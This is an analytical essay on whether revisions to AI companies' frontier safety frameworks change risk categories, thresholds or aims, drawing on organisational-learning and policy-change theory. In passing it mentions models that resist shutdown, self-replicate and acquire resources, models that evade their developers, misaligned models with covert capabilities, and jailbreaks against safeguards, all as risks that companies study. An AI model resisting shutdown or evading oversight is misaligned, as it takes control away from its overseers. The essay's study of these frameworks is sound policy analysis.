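# Do AI companies' safety frameworks change their risk categories or only their thresholds?

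## What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for a few extreme risks from its most capable models, known as frontier models. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit security flaws faster than anyone can repair them, or take over so much of AI research that its developers lose control of the research. The company lists the dangers it watches for, describes how capable a model must become before each danger is real, and states what it will do then. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, though Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace laws in California, New York and the European Union back to them.

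Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy, and four more joined them later. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides the first three, these were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six organisations that had made the Seoul promise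 but not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 and still listed by Anthropic as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting it.

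### How much harm counts

Each company first has to decide how bad an outcome must be for its framework to apply, because other policies cover lesser harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without figures, as the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition, and uses separate documents to address laws that define it. Google also gives no figures. It refers to "severe" harm throughout its framework and, since April 2026, to a lesser grade called "significant", but gives no measure for distinguishing the two.

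OpenAI's definition would cover a chemical attack that killed three thousand people. Anthropic's probably would not, if one reads the footnote by itself, because an attack on that scale would neither threaten humanity's survival nor disrupt the global order. But the footnote gives examples and no minimum, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic writes of "catastrophic damages" without saying how many deaths that means. Anthropic specifies a scale of harm only for newly invented weapons, where it refers to events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Its threshold therefore looks higher than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. It is unclear where Google's threshold lies.

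Readers can see when OpenAI changes its numbers. Anthropic, by contrast, could interpret "catastrophic" more narrowly or more broadly without changing a word of its policy. Even with numbers, OpenAI must still judge whether a given ability could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths, which is the hard part.

### From risk category to decision rule

Within that limit, a company chooses its risk categories, which are the kinds of harm or dangerous capability that the framework covers. METR found that the three most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The full lists differ between companies and have changed over time. OpenAI publishes five criteria for including a category. The harm must be severe, "net new" (meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of, say, 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. There must also be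 a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the capability. A severe risk can therefore be left off the list because nobody knows how to test for it.

A risk category is too broad to act on. "Cyberattack", for example, covers both a teenager defacing a website and a government cutting off another country's electricity. A threat model narrows the category by describing who or what would cause the harm, and by which steps. The harm may come from a customer who misuses the AI model, or from a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs it without the company's controls. It may also come from the AI model itself if it is misaligned, which means that training has left it with aims its developers did not intend.

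The company uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability within a category at which the framework calls for action. Google, which describes this step most plainly, traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The thresholds are mostly prose descriptions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) faulted the frameworks of five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

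Companies run evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The threshold describes what a model could do for a real attacker, which no one can safely try, so an evaluation measures a related ability that can be tested. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. It starts with automated tests, for which it fixes in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. If doubt remains, it can order slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence and recommends a verdict to the company's leadership. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an alert a little below each threshold, to keep a model from crossing it unnoticed between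 assessments. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply safeguards, which are measures that reduce the model's risk. Some safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. Google rates these using a numbered scale from the research institute RAND, on which a higher level means defence against stronger attackers. Other safeguards control how the model is used. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and vetting customers.

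The last component is the decision rule, which states what the company will do at the threshold and whether it will stop if safeguards are missing. OpenAI will not release a model at its lower threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the upper threshold, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Google goes ahead if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, it applies that test only to release outside the company, and it may consider what other companies' models can already do. Each company decides for itself what counts as sufficient, good enough or acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the same twelve documents, concluded that commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it kept its word.

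### ASLs, CCLs, High and Critical

The three companies' frameworks are more similar than their different terms make them seem. Each company requires a higher level of protection when a model reaches a higher level of ability. They differ in whether they name the level of ability or the level of protection.

Anthropic calls its levels of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each ASL is a numbered set of safeguards, and ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2. Before October 2024 the term also referred to models, so the phrase "an ASL-2 model" appears in older writing. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the safeguards on its current models, but no longer uses them to set the safeguards for future models.

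Google DeepMind defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and recommends a level of security for each. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for risks of significant but not severe harm. TCLs are unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are whole risk categories.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each Tracked Category, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI also uses "High" for the standard of safeguards that a High model requires. For more than a year after version 2 of the framework came out, Critical described only hypothetical models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with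 the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

The three companies' frameworks are most alike in biology and chemistry, where each sets a threshold for help given to people who lack expertise or wealth.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | Biological and Chemical, High | CBRN uplift level 1, a CCL (CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) |
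| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they could then do | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Point of comparison | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
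| Safeguards | ASL-3 protections | High standard, for security and against misuse | Security level 2+, with limits on use fitted to the case |

OpenAI measures how much help a model gives against a fixed 2021 baseline. If it used whatever is on the internet today instead, each new rival model would make OpenAI's models look less dangerous.

### One row from Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's entry in that table comes from the first row of a longer table in version 3.4 of its framework. That row and the material around it contain all the parts of a framework.

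The harm is "catastrophic damages", in the plain meaning described above. The risk category is chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist; novel ones have a separate row. The threat model involves individuals and relatively small teams, with perhaps an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who get help from Anthropic's own products or from a stolen copy of the weights. A model reaches the capability threshold when it can "significantly help" such people create or obtain one of these weapons and deploy it. Much depends on the word "significantly", which Anthropic does not quantify.

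The row names no evaluation. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It commits to publishing its evidence afterwards, in a Risk Report every three to six months. As an example of past evidence, METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The Risk Reports contain more argument than scoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

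The safeguards are the ASL-3 protections. They include automatic filters, called classifiers, that are at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for this purpose. Trusted users can get exemptions from the filters. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions), has its own testers look for them, and maintains security controls around the model's weights. It reserves the right to change the details as long as the protections as a whole get no weaker.

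The decision rule is split across two columns. One states Anthropic's own plan, which is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. The other recommends an industry-wide standard under which a developer should make a strong argument that these individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but says it cannot guarantee it, and the row does not commit the company to stopping if the argument fails. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the Risk Report must explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had a blunter rule, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk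 acceptable.

Anthropic could revise this row in several ways. Adding nuclear weapons would widen the category, while replacing "undergraduate" with "doctorate" would change only the threshold. Anthropic could also change the threat model by no longer considering thieves, or restore the promise to stop without changing any other part. A company can announce any of these changes as an update, so that label alone doesn't show which part changed. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, four of them between April and July 2026, while Google DeepMind has issued four in all.

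## Single-loop and double-loop learning

An organisation that rewrites its rules may be seeking a better way to reach the same aim, or it may have changed the aim. Chris Argyris, who taught at Harvard, and his co-author Donald Schön built a theory of organisations around this difference. In single-loop learning, people correct an error by changing what they do, or their assumptions about what works, while their aims and values stay fixed. In double-loop learning, they correct it by questioning and changing those aims and values. Argyris and Schön set out double-loop learning in 1974, applied both terms to whole organisations in a 1978 book (summarised in Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*), and restated the theory in 1996 in *Organizational Learning II*.

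### The two loops

*What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, the opening chapter of *Organizational Learning II* (Argyris and Schön, 1996), begins with the theory of action, a rule of the form "to get consequence C in situation S, do A." The rule rests on the value people place on C and the assumptions that lead them to expect C from A. For example, marketing managers might run an advertising campaign to keep monthly sales on target. The level of sales is their governing variable, meaning an aim or value that their actions should keep within acceptable limits. The campaign is their action strategy, and the resulting sales are the consequence.

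The managers compare the consequence with what they expected. Argyris and Schön call any mismatch an error, even if it is a welcome surprise, like the mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. If sales fall short and the managers design a better campaign, they have changed only their strategy. That path from the consequence back to the strategy is the single loop. But they might also ask whether they should be chasing that sales figure at all. A second path then runs from the consequence to the governing variable, and a new aim will usually bring new strategies.

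*Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991) illustrates single-loop learning with a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68 degrees. A thermostat that could ask why it was set to 68, and whether another temperature would heat the room more economically, would be doing double-loop learning. The comparison goes back to W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, from which Argyris and Schön borrowed the distinction. In Ashby's version, the setting changes and the system holds the room at the new temperature, without anyone having to question the setting. If somebody turns the dial on a whim, the governing variable (the setting) changes although nobody has learned anything, so the change fits Ashby's version but not Argyris's.

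Argyris and Schön work through a harder case, in which the managers of a chemical firm wanted sales and earnings to grow and set up a research division to invent technologies for that purpose. The division did so, but its inventions didn't fit the business. The firm made intermediate materials for other manufacturers, and to profit from some of the inventions it would have had to make and sell consumer products, with unfamiliar marketing and much shorter product lives. The managers also valued predictability, perhaps without ever having said so. The better the division did its job, the more it upset them, so making it more efficient could not solve the problem. They first had to notice that two of their own norms, growth and predictability, were in conflict.

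Such a conflict may end with the chief executive siding with the researchers and overruling everyone else, or with the factions compromising because none of them can win. Argyris and Schön count neither outcome as learning, since nobody gains a new understanding of the conflict. The managers may instead find a kind of research that promises growth within the existing business, which is a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem. Or they may work out how much growth they would give up for how much predictability, or go further and ask why they wanted that rate of growth and who needed things to be predictable. If this inquiry leads them to reorder their norms, it is double-loop learning. A firm could arrive at much the same priorities through a power struggle, so someone who saw only the priorities could not tell whether they came from learning.

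### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Argyris and Schön distinguish between an espoused theory, which people say guides their actions, and a theory-in-use, which actually guides them. Asking people about their theory-in-use is little help, so an observer has to reconstruct it from what they do, and may form several versions to test against further observation. The two theories can differ for innocent reasons, because skilled people often know more than they can put into words. In other cases the difference is undiscussable, because pointing it out would embarrass or threaten someone.

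In one of Argyris's company cases, a project manager at a leading management consulting firm called a meeting to review a job his team had just finished. The client was largely satisfied, but the manager thought the team had delivered less than the firm had promised. To get an honest discussion, he brought in an outside consultant whom the team trusted, had the meeting tape-recorded, and invited criticism of himself. For about three hours he listened to the team's criticism and admitted mistakes. Then he asked what errors the team members might have made. They replied that the clients had been arrogant and closed to change, and that the team's own managers had been unavailable and badly prepared. The best suggestion anyone offered was that the team should promise less in future.

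These consultants said they believed in continuous improvement, and Argyris doesn't doubt their sincerity. In practice they looked for the causes of failure everywhere except in their own work. Their suggestion to promise less would have changed the team's target, which is a governing variable of a sort. But Argyris treats the suggestion as an evasion, because the team wanted to lower its aim to avoid examining its performance. Lowering a target for that reason is not a sign of double-loop learning.

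### Model I, Model II and defensive routines

Argyris traces such behaviour to four values he found beneath most people's theories-in-use. People try to stay in unilateral control, to win and avoid losing, to suppress negative feelings, and to be as rational as possible, by which they mean setting clear objectives and judging themselves by whether they met them. He and Schön call this pattern Model I. The four values are its governing variables, and the resulting strategy is to manage the situation alone and keep one's reasoning private. Other people find this controlling and defend themselves in the same way. Each side forms opinions of the other that it never tests, and people withhold the information that would expose an error.

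Later in their 1996 book, Argyris and Schön describe a large electronics firm whose chief executive told the head of information technology that his department was too large, cost too much and gave inadequate service. The department head asked his staff for a plan. They answered that planning was pointless because the managers they served didn't know what they wanted. He thought they were acting like babies, but didn't say so for fear of making matters worse. Some of his staff could guess his thoughts almost word for word, but they kept quiet for the same reason.

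Habits like these are defensive routines when they become an organisation's usual way of avoiding embarrassment. Mixed messages and taboo subjects are examples. Argyris and Schön imagine a chief executive who discovers that an innovation needs 275 signatures before it can go ahead. Cutting the number of signatures would correct the error but leave in place the routine that let it survive. To address the routine, the executive would have to ask how long people had known about the signatures and what had stopped them from objecting, but the routine lasts because such questions are unwelcome.

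Argyris and Schön identify people's theories-in-use mainly by observing them and tape-recording their conversations. They consider evidence from seminars slightly weaker. In one seminar exercise, participants wrote out a difficult conversation in one column and, beside it, what they had thought or felt but not said. At Harvard in 1993, Argyris showed 37 financial executives a selection of their own unspoken thoughts. The executives judged the writers to be opinionated, angry and not listening, then noticed that their own judgments had the same faults. Argyris told them that nearly 6,000 people around the world had responded to difficult issues in a similar way. That is a large number, but the conversations were recollected or imagined, and the participants had chosen problems they found hard. The exercise is good evidence of how people handle awkward conversations, but it leaves open whether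 the same habits keep a whole company from revising its aims.

In the alternative, Model II, people say openly what they think of one another's conduct, treat those opinions as claims that could be wrong, test them in public, and share control of the inquiry. Argyris and Schön think organisations need something like this to engage in double-loop learning regularly. Almost everyone they studied had a theory-in-use that worked against such learning, especially when the subject was embarrassing or threatening.

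### Hall's three orders of policy change

Single-loop learning covers both the manager who spends slightly more on advertising and the one who gives up advertising and opens shops. The political scientist Peter Hall distinguishes these kinds of change in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) by dividing a policy into its goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument may be an old age pension, and the setting is the amount it pays. A first-order change alters only the settings. A second-order change alters the instruments as well, and a third-order change alters all three, including the order of priority among the goals. First-order and second-order changes would both normally count as single-loop learning.

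Hall tested the scheme on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Officials made first-order changes at least once a year, adjusting interest rates, taxes and spending in light of the previous year's results. Hall examines three second-order changes. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced quantitative limits on bank lending with a system that relied mainly on interest rates. The money supply then grew by 60 percent in 1972–73, and the government went back to quantitative limits. In 1976 the Treasury began to cap departments' spending in pounds, after spending had exceeded plans by an unexplained £4.9 billion in 1974–75. Between 1981 and 1985 Margaret Thatcher's government gradually gave up rigid targets for the growth of the money supply. Officials played the leading part in all three changes, mainly because they were dissatisfied with how the existing instrument worked.

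The third-order change was the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. For most of the postwar period, British governments had followed John Maynard Keynes in believing that they could hold down unemployment by adjusting taxes and spending. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which the Keynesian framework could not explain. Forecasts went wrong, and policies built on them failed. Ministers tried limiting pay rises through incomes policies, which undermined the framework further, because part of its appeal had been that a government could manage the economy without interfering in individual wages and prices. The Treasury lost authority, and journalists, brokers and new research institutes took up the argument. Thatcher's Conservatives adopted monetarism, won the 1979 election and made inflation, rather than unemployment, the chief concern. Thatcher then filled the Cabinet's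 economic committees with supporters and appointed an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, although most British economists were still Keynesians.

James Callaghan's Labour government had already experimented with monetary targets in 1976, and some analysts date monetarism in Britain from then. Hall disagrees, because Labour ministers still held themselves responsible for unemployment and still believed in incomes policies. They were using a monetarist instrument for Keynesian goals. Hall also compares Thatcher with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister elected in 1970. Although both promised to lower inflation, cut taxes and reduce the role of the state, Heath went back to stimulating the economy when recession loomed and Thatcher did not. Hall argues that Heath did so because he had no alternative economic theory.

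Hall concludes that lower-order changes don't add up to a third-order one, which needs events that the old framework can't explain and a shift in who has authority. He draws this from one field of policy in one country, and he grants that no single case could settle the matter. *Policy networks and policy learning* compares his case with British economic policy in the early 1960s and suggests that his definition of third-order change may be too restrictive. The definition does leave a gap, because a government that changed its goals but kept the same instruments would fit none of the three orders. Carstensen, in *Of paradigms and power*, follows British policy from John Major to David Cameron and finds that successive leaders gradually reinterpreted the ruling ideas. That period comes after Hall's, so the finding doesn't refute his account of 1979, but it does suggest that a framework can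 change a good deal without a break.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think the idea of organisational learning rests on a confusion. Geoffrey Vickers argued that "organizational learning" can only mean learning by individuals who work in organisations. Friedman, Lipshitz and Popper (2005), in *The Mystification of Organizational Learning*, list treating organisations as if they were human among five reasons why the idea remains elusive. Argyris and Schön reply that individuals can learn on an organisation's behalf, provided its members have procedures for deciding in its name, delegate authority to act for it, and know who belongs. On their account, what an employee discovers becomes the organisation's learning only when it changes how the organisation works and becomes part of its files, its procedures or its members' shared understanding. They thereby concede a good part of the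 objection, since any claim that a company has learned something must then be a claim about what particular people found out and changed.

A more practical complaint is that researchers seldom test the theory. In *Chic, Mystique, and Misconception*, Lipshitz (2000) found that other scholars often cite Argyris and Schön to support an argument without following or criticising their work. He attributes this superficial influence to the pair's focus on aspects of learning that are important and attractive but hard to achieve. Argyris and Schön can answer that they do test the theory. They record conversations, predict what will follow from certain ways of talking, and check that different observers score the transcripts alike. But these tests cover only face-to-face conversations. To find double-loop learning in a whole company, an observer has to know the company's actual aims before and after,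 and on Argyris and Schön's own account cannot rely on what the company says they are.

Analysts also draw the line between the loops in different places, and the theory's founders have changed where they draw it. By Psych Safety's summary, the 1978 book counts a change in an organisation's underlying norms, policies or objectives as double-loop learning. In 1996 Argyris and Schön require a change in values, and they count a changed assumption about what works as single-loop learning. On that definition, a manager who stops believing that advertising sells soap and cuts the price instead is still in the single loop, because she wants the same sales as before. Even the thermostat example is ambiguous. If the owner questions the setting of 68 degrees and turns it down to 65 to save fuel, Argyris would call this double-loop learning, but in Hall's scheme it looks like the smallest kind of change,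 a new setting on the same instrument with the same goal of a warm room.

Single-loop and double-loop learning are harder to tell apart in large organisations, because an aim of one department may be only a means for the company as a whole. A bank that speeds up the handling of paper in one division, for example, might then have to change how it judges and rewards work in all of them. Argyris and Schön accept that the boundary between their categories is unclear. They grade double-loop learning by how central the changed values were, so a new standard of product quality matters less than a new view of growth. This is sensible, but it requires the analyst to show, with evidence, which values were central before the change.

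Writers disagree even about how many levels of learning there are. Some add a "triple loop". Argyris and Schön also describe deuterolearning, Gregory Bateson's term for learning how to learn. An organisation's members do this when they discover and change the habits that govern how they inquire into problems. Argyris and Schön treat it as a kind of double-loop learning, whereas Hall would make it a fourth order.

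A changed aim is also not always a better one. A hospital that decided to put profit before patients would have changed a governing variable. Argyris and Schön say that one can judge whether such a change is desirable only by examining the change itself and the inquiry that led to it. They also say that learning in general can serve bad ends, and give the example of Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy, which learned to send its victims to the gas chambers more efficiently.

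People can also draw the wrong lesson. In 1988 Barbara Levitt and James March described several ways this happens, which Argyris and Schön discuss at length. In superstitious learning, managers bring in a new policy, see profits rise and credit the policy, when the cause was an improving market. In a competence trap, an organisation keeps doing what once worked after conditions have changed. Learning from experience is hard because an organisation has few cases and often can't be sure what caused what. If it learns through frequent small adjustments, it may merely drift. If it waits for rare disasters, arguments over blame and liability get in the way of finding the cause. Argyris and Schön reply that these dangers affect which method of inquiry to use in a given situation, not whether organisations can learn. That seems right, but the dangers also mean that an organisation may sincerely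 question its aims, change them and still be mistaken.

### What a revised policy can show

In this theory, a written policy is one of the places where an organisation stores what its members have learned, so that the lesson survives when they leave. It is also a statement of espoused theory, and Argyris and Schön warn that policy statements quite often do not match what the organisation does. They therefore look for a change in behaviour, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient evidence of learning, since behaviour can also change through forgetting, decline or chance.

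To count as evidence of double-loop learning, a revised frontier safety framework would need to contain a changed aim or value, such as a different view of which harms the company must prevent or how much risk it may impose on others for the sake of a benefit. It would also need to connect that change to something that had contradicted the company's expectations, and to give reasons for preferring the new aim. A better test or a stronger safeguard that serves the same aim would be single-loop learning, while a new risk category or a moved threshold could be either, depending on why the company made the change. Even a framework that met all these conditions would establish only what the company espouses. Readers could not tell from the text whether the new priorities came from inquiry or from one faction prevailing over another, which subjects nobody had dared to raise, or whether staff now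 make different decisions, particularly when following the new rule goes against the company's interests.

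## How to tell a change of category from a change of threshold

Anyone with two versions of a framework side by side can see whether the list of risk categories has changed. It is much harder to see whether the company has questioned its aims. A simple argument offers a shortcut from the list to the aims:

1. A framework's risk categories are its governing variables, because they name what the company is trying to prevent.
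2. Its capability thresholds are settings, because they fix only the point at which the company acts.
3. So a company that adds or drops a category has engaged in double-loop learning, and a company that moves a threshold has engaged in single-loop learning.

The argument resembles Hall's separation of a policy's goals from its settings. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), which cites Argyris and Schön, makes an even closer suggestion about the rules organisations write for their AI systems. After a failure, the organisation should ask whether the factors it already considers can explain what happened. If so, it may only need to refine a boundary or a threshold. Otherwise, it needs a new factor. This question is useful, but it concerns how completely the organisation understands the world, and an organisation can add a missing factor without changing its goals.

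### Aims and assumptions in both parts

A company that aims to prevent mass death lists "biological weapons" as a risk category because it believes they are one way mass death could happen. Argyris and Schön class a change to that kind of belief as single-loop learning. They describe a social service agency that sorts its clients into groups such as "single parents" and "abused children", although its social workers know that these groups miss important facts about the clients. Argyris and Schön use the case to show that an organisation can know less than its members. It also shows that categories can be wrong while aims are sound, since the agency could draw up better groups and still want the same things for its clients. A list of risk categories also reveals a company's priorities, because the company watches some dangers and neglects others, so a change in the list may come from a new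 priority or from a new belief about where the danger lies.

Questioning a threshold can also mean questioning an aim. In Argyris's example, a thermostat that asked why it was set to 68 degrees would be doing double-loop learning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI half marks for describing its risk tolerance in words, partly because the Critical thresholds implicitly describe outcomes the company finds unacceptable. On that reading, OpenAI's thresholds reflect its values, as does its choice of categories.

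*Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* (Howlett and Cashore, 2007) divides Hall's settings into those that specify an end, such as the width of the strip a forestry policy protects along a stream, and those that adjust a means, such as the level of a subsidy. A capability threshold is more like the protected strip, because it marks how far a danger may grow before the company acts. The test score that sends a model for closer study is more like the subsidy. If OpenAI raised that score because the test had become too easy, it would be adjusting a means. If it raised the High threshold in biology from helping novices to helping trained biologists, it would be tolerating help to novices that it now guards against, unless it had learned that novices always fail at some later step.

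Small changes of setting can also add up to a new paradigm, though Hall pointed out that this does not happen automatically. Howlett and Cashore cite research on two decades of farm policy in the European Union, Canada and Australia, where gradual changes in settings and instruments ended in a new paradigm. For them, the important question is whether successive changes keep going in one direction or move back and forth around the same point. Someone who compares each framework only with the version before it could miss a gradual rise in a threshold.

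### Adding a category under a standing rule

A company can add a risk category without changing its aims. One of OpenAI's five criteria for a Tracked Category is that the capability can be measured, so a risk that meets the other four will qualify once somebody builds a good test. OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, which are risks it studies but does not yet give thresholds. One of them is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Under "potential response", OpenAI writes that it would convert this item to a Tracked Category.

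Even a drastic change can follow from a standing rule. Howlett and Cashore call this pattern "thermostatic" and give the example of logging practice in the US Pacific Northwest, which changed fundamentally to protect endangered species. Existing institutions set off the change, and the formal objectives stayed in place.

But the criteria contain value judgments. OpenAI requires a harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out harms that build up slowly and that people could still stop. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's framework, grants that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out. But it argues that persuasion by AI might be impossible to undo, because the people affected would have been persuaded not to undo it.

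OpenAI could accept this objection in two ways. It could decide that persuasion meets the criterion after all, which would correct a factual judgment. Or it could drop the criterion and take responsibility for slow, reversible harms as well, which would change what it is trying to prevent. Readers would see the same new category in either case, so they would have to check whether the admission criteria had changed too.

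### A different danger under the same heading

A company can also keep a category and change the danger it covers. The wording of a threshold often specifies who would cause the harm and with what weapon, so it contains much of the threat model. For example, OpenAI's two thresholds for biology and chemistry describe different events. High covers novices who create known threats, where the risk is more frequent terrorist attacks. Critical covers an expert who develops a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can make a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI warns that a new threat of this kind could kill millions.

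Suppose a company had only the threshold about novices and replaced it with the one about experts. The heading would still be "Biological and Chemical", but the company would no longer be guarding against simpler attacks. It might have found that novices fail even with a model's help, in which case it would have corrected an assumption. Or it might have decided that attacks with a few thousand victims no longer justified restricting its customers, in which case it would have changed how it weighs lives against the usefulness of its product. Under the shortcut, this second change would still count as single-loop learning because only a threshold had moved.

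### Changing only the promise

Many of the actions in these frameworks are "if-then commitments", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as protocols that trigger specific responses when models reach predefined capability thresholds. The categories and thresholds make up the "if", and a company can change the "then" without changing either of them. Two companies may agree entirely about which models are dangerous but differ in how much risk they are willing to impose on other people, so that one stops when it builds such a model while the other publishes a report and continues.

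A promise is sometimes only a means to an aim, and a company can drop the promise while keeping the aim. For example, it might drop a promise to stop because it has come to believe that its rivals would carry on regardless and the world would be no safer. It would still aim to reduce the total danger. But it might also drop the promise because stopping would mean giving up too much, in which case it would have changed how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety.

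### Three tests for any edit

Because the headings are such a poor guide, a reader has to examine what each edit does and why the company made it. Three questions help:

1. **Coverage:** Does some model or harm that was outside the framework now call for action, or the reverse?
2. **Reason:** Has the company changed its stated reason for concern?
3. **Duty:** Has the duty that follows changed?

To apply the coverage test, a reader can imagine several models and check how each version of the framework would treat them. The result can depend on how a list of examples is introduced. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive frameworks commitment by commitment, treating a list introduced by "including" as defining a commitment's scope and a list introduced by "such as" as only illustrating it. Under these rules, a company that cuts "nuclear" from "weapons, including biological, chemical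 and nuclear" narrows its commitment, but the same cut from a "such as" list leaves the commitment unchanged.

For the duty test, Zhu ranks verbs by strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice are strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A company that switches to a weaker verb has weakened its duty even if the action stays the same. The duty also changes if the company names a different action, gives the job to someone else or discloses less about the result.

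The reason test is harder to apply. Zhu's codebook counts a change as material if it alters the scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence of a commitment, all of which fall under coverage or duty. It has no code for a changed reason, and it leaves out passages that describe the risks. These choices suit Zhu's purpose of measuring how many changed commitments companies disclose, and they probably also make the coding more consistent. Three separate runs of a language model agreed closely on which changes were material, scoring 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the rules are repeatable but doesn't establish that they are right, because no person other than Zhu coded the texts independently.

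Reasons would be harder to code this way. A company may give several reasons, none, or only one for a revision that contains dozens of edits. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to a framework, but Zhu notes that it doesn't have to identify each changed commitment. Readers may therefore not know which edits the company's reason explains.

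Coverage and duty show whether an edit makes a practical difference. The reason for the edit is the main sign of whether the company questioned its aims, but a new reason may reflect only a new fact. For example, a company could edit its framework because "models can now do this" without changing any of its values, whereas "we were wrong to count only deaths" would express a change in values.

### Five invented edits

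Suppose a company has one category for chemical and biological weapons, and a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help a science graduate make either kind. The company then splits the category in two and gives each half the same threshold, explanation and safeguards. Every imaginary model gets the same treatment as before, so the edit fails all three tests. The company has only reorganised its document, although it now has one more category. It may find it easier to relax one half later, but that would be a separate edit.

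Renaming a category without changing its definition, such as from "Cyberattack" to "Digital security", makes no difference on any of the three tests. If a company renames "Cyberattack" as "Loss of control" and also starts to discuss models that evade their developers, the reason test would show a difference, but because of the new discussion rather than the new name.

A company can also keep a category but raise its threshold out of reach. Suppose a framework used to require action when a model could help a small group shut down a city's electricity, and now requires it only when a model can shut down every power grid on a continent at the same time, without human help. The coverage test shows a very large change, because the company can now release models that it would previously have had to restrict. The duty is worded the same but no longer applies to any model the company is likely to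 build. In practice the company has nearly abandoned the category, although under the shortcut this would count as a mere adjustment. If the company gives no reason, readers can tell that it now tolerates more danger, but not whether it reconsidered its earlier limit or simply found it inconvenient.

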